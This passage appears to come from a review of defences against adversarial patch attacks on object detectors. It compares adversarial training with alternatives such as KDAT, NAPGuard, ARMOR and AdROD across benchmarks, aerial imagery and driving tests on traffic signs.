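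More importantly, the attacker did not adapt the patches to the defended detector. In a separate test on 100 images, Levi and colleagues had the attacker compute a new patch against KDAT. This took 351 optimisation steps on average instead of 325 for Faster R-CNN, and 426 instead of 384 for DETR. An increase of about a tenth would hardly hinder an attacker. KDAT seems to teach a detector to disregard a stock of ready-made patches, as fine-tuning on stored images did in Winter and colleagues' benchmark. The detector can do this without giving up the fragile features that help on clean photographs, so its clean score is unlikely to fall much.

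KDAT may still be useful against attackers who reuse published patches. On the Inria photographs, with patches not used in training, it raised Faster R-CNN's score from 39.7 to 91.4 in the best case and from 47.2 to 68.5 in the weakest. With printed patches on shop products, the score on attacked images rose from 56.8 to 78.8, while the clean score fell from 96.9 to 95.6. But the test set for printed patches had only 30 attacked photographs, and Levi and colleagues reserved a third of the test set for choosing settings.

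### A benchmark of patch defences

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors and 13 attacks, and built a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Most of the defences look for the patch and remove it. Only Ad-YOLO closely resembles adversarial training, because it adds a "patch" class to the detector and trains it on patched images.

Without a defence, the detectors' average AP50 for people was 30.7. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, and Ad-YOLO raised it to 63.1. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a camera feed.

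The defences that learn from example patches had overfitted to those patches. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of these defences on part of the new dataset and tested them on patch types inside and outside it. The inside column averages results over five attacks.

| Defence | Inside the new training set | AdvCloak (outside) | AdvTshirt (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
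| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Zheng and colleagues highlight an average gain of 15.09 points over all seven attacks. The gain averages about 10 points on the patch types in the new training set and about 29 on the two outside it. A single result, SAC on AdvCloak, accounts for a fifth of the total. More varied training patches clearly help, but Ad-YOLO, the defence most similar to adversarial training, remained weak on the two types outside the training set.

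Zheng and colleagues also attacked the defences with full knowledge of how they work. SAC was easy to get around, and most of the others lost much of their benefit. PAD held up best, which they attribute to its large segmentation model making useful gradients hard to compute. That is weak evidence of robustness, because a different attack might still succeed. RobustDet also looked robust until someone attacked it with better-chosen steps.

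The benchmark scores probably overstate robustness against an attacker who can cover a whole body. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use whole-image adversarial training, including NAPGuard, SAC and Ad-YOLO, against clothing optimised with knowledge of each defence. None scored above 6.0.

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 phone photos of them at distances of up to 9 metres, under five light levels and from different angles. Patches worked best close up, in dim light and within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. PAD did worse than several defences it had beaten in the digital tests, because it sometimes misclassified people as patches and removed them.

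### Aerial images with little training data

Wang, Lau and colleagues developed ARMOR, which uses random patches and blacked-out backgrounds, as a substitute for adversarial training. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning on their 780 training images, but it scored poorly and they left the scores out of the paper. Readers can't tell how badly it did, or whether an adversarially pretrained backbone would have helped.

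The measure is the detector's average confidence in each real car, and 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting a detection. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on the same images with simulated weather.

| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch made for the undefended detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
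| Printed patch on a real car's roof | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

A stronger attack, which started from a random pattern, reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48. Most of the gain in confidence came from blacking out the background. Training with random patches alone raised confidence under a patch made for the detector from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding a training phase with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. ARMOR lost the most clean confidence on the moving toy cars, whose blur did not appear in its training images.

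The results look very different when measured by average precision (AP). Under the patch made for it, the fine-tuned detector had an AP of 0.95 and ARMOR 0.97. AP depends only on the order of the predictions, so low confidence doesn't reduce it if the attacked cars still rank above everything else. In this scene, a developer could have recovered most of the missing cars by lowering the confidence threshold, with few false alarms. That might not work on a busier street, and the digital test had only 63 images from one fixed camera.

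### Driving, and patches that differ from training

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested what happens when the attacked object differs from the one in training. They trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people, and compared them with AdROD, which trains only on clean images. For each video frame, AdROD uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors that each shuffle the input pixels differently. A patch that fools one of them often fails on the others.

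The table gives attack success rates. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed the box badly.

| Attacked object and patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
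| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training was the best defence for the class it was trained on, helped somewhat for traffic lights and cars, and was useless for people. The type of patch also mattered. Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns, and at up to 30% opacity the detector trained on patched stop signs did worse than AdROD, although it had done better than AdROD against solid patches. The detector trained on patched people did noticeably worse still, since both the class and the type of pattern were new to it.

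The class result comes from training on one class at a time, so it is less serious than it looks. PBCAT puts patches on objects of all 80 COCO classes without extra computation. The difference in pattern type is harder to fix because nobody can list every pattern an attacker might use.

Adversarial training lowered each detector's AP50 on clean COCO images from 56.2 to 53.9. AdROD, which runs several detectors, scored 54.1 but takes 13 times as long as a single detector. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, and adds 3% to the running time in normal operation.

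Wu and colleagues computed the patches in this comparison on the undefended detector. In a further test, they attacked AdROD with knowledge of its design, which raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. They did not report the same test for the adversarially trained detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' clothes fooled an adversarially trained detector 14 times as often when they were designed to fool that detector, so the 15% and 19% could rise considerably under such an attack.

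Wu and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres. The patch fooled the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. It fooled AdROD in 2.5% of frames on average. The detector trained on stop-sign patches did about as well as AdROD, and the one trained on people did much worse.

### Evidence from commercial systems

Attacks on commercial products work at least some of the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition system in real driving. The attackers had no access to the system's internals.

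*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than tests on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. If a car detects a stop sign once from far away, hiding it in later frames may have no effect.

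This memory makes it harder to infer a vehicle's safety from its detector's scores. A patch that hides a sign from the detector in 60% of frames might never affect such a car, or might affect it on every approach if the missed frames come first.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of adversarial training. That would require running the same attacks on two versions of a product, one with adversarial training and one without, and no such test appears to have been published. The closest is a vehicle security challenge in which an outside team recorded a car approaching patched signs at 20 km/h. Wu and colleagues later ran their detectors on the recordings, and AdROD cut the success rate of one patch from 75.9% to 31.0%. They did not report results on the recordings for their adversarially trained detectors.

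Physical trials are also hard to compare because lighting and camera angle vary between them. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by testing 23 published attacks in a driving simulator, where every pattern appears under the same weather, sun position and viewing angle. It reports more than 8,000 evaluations on 48 detectors. The detectors are standard models such as Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and DINO, and none was adversarially trained.
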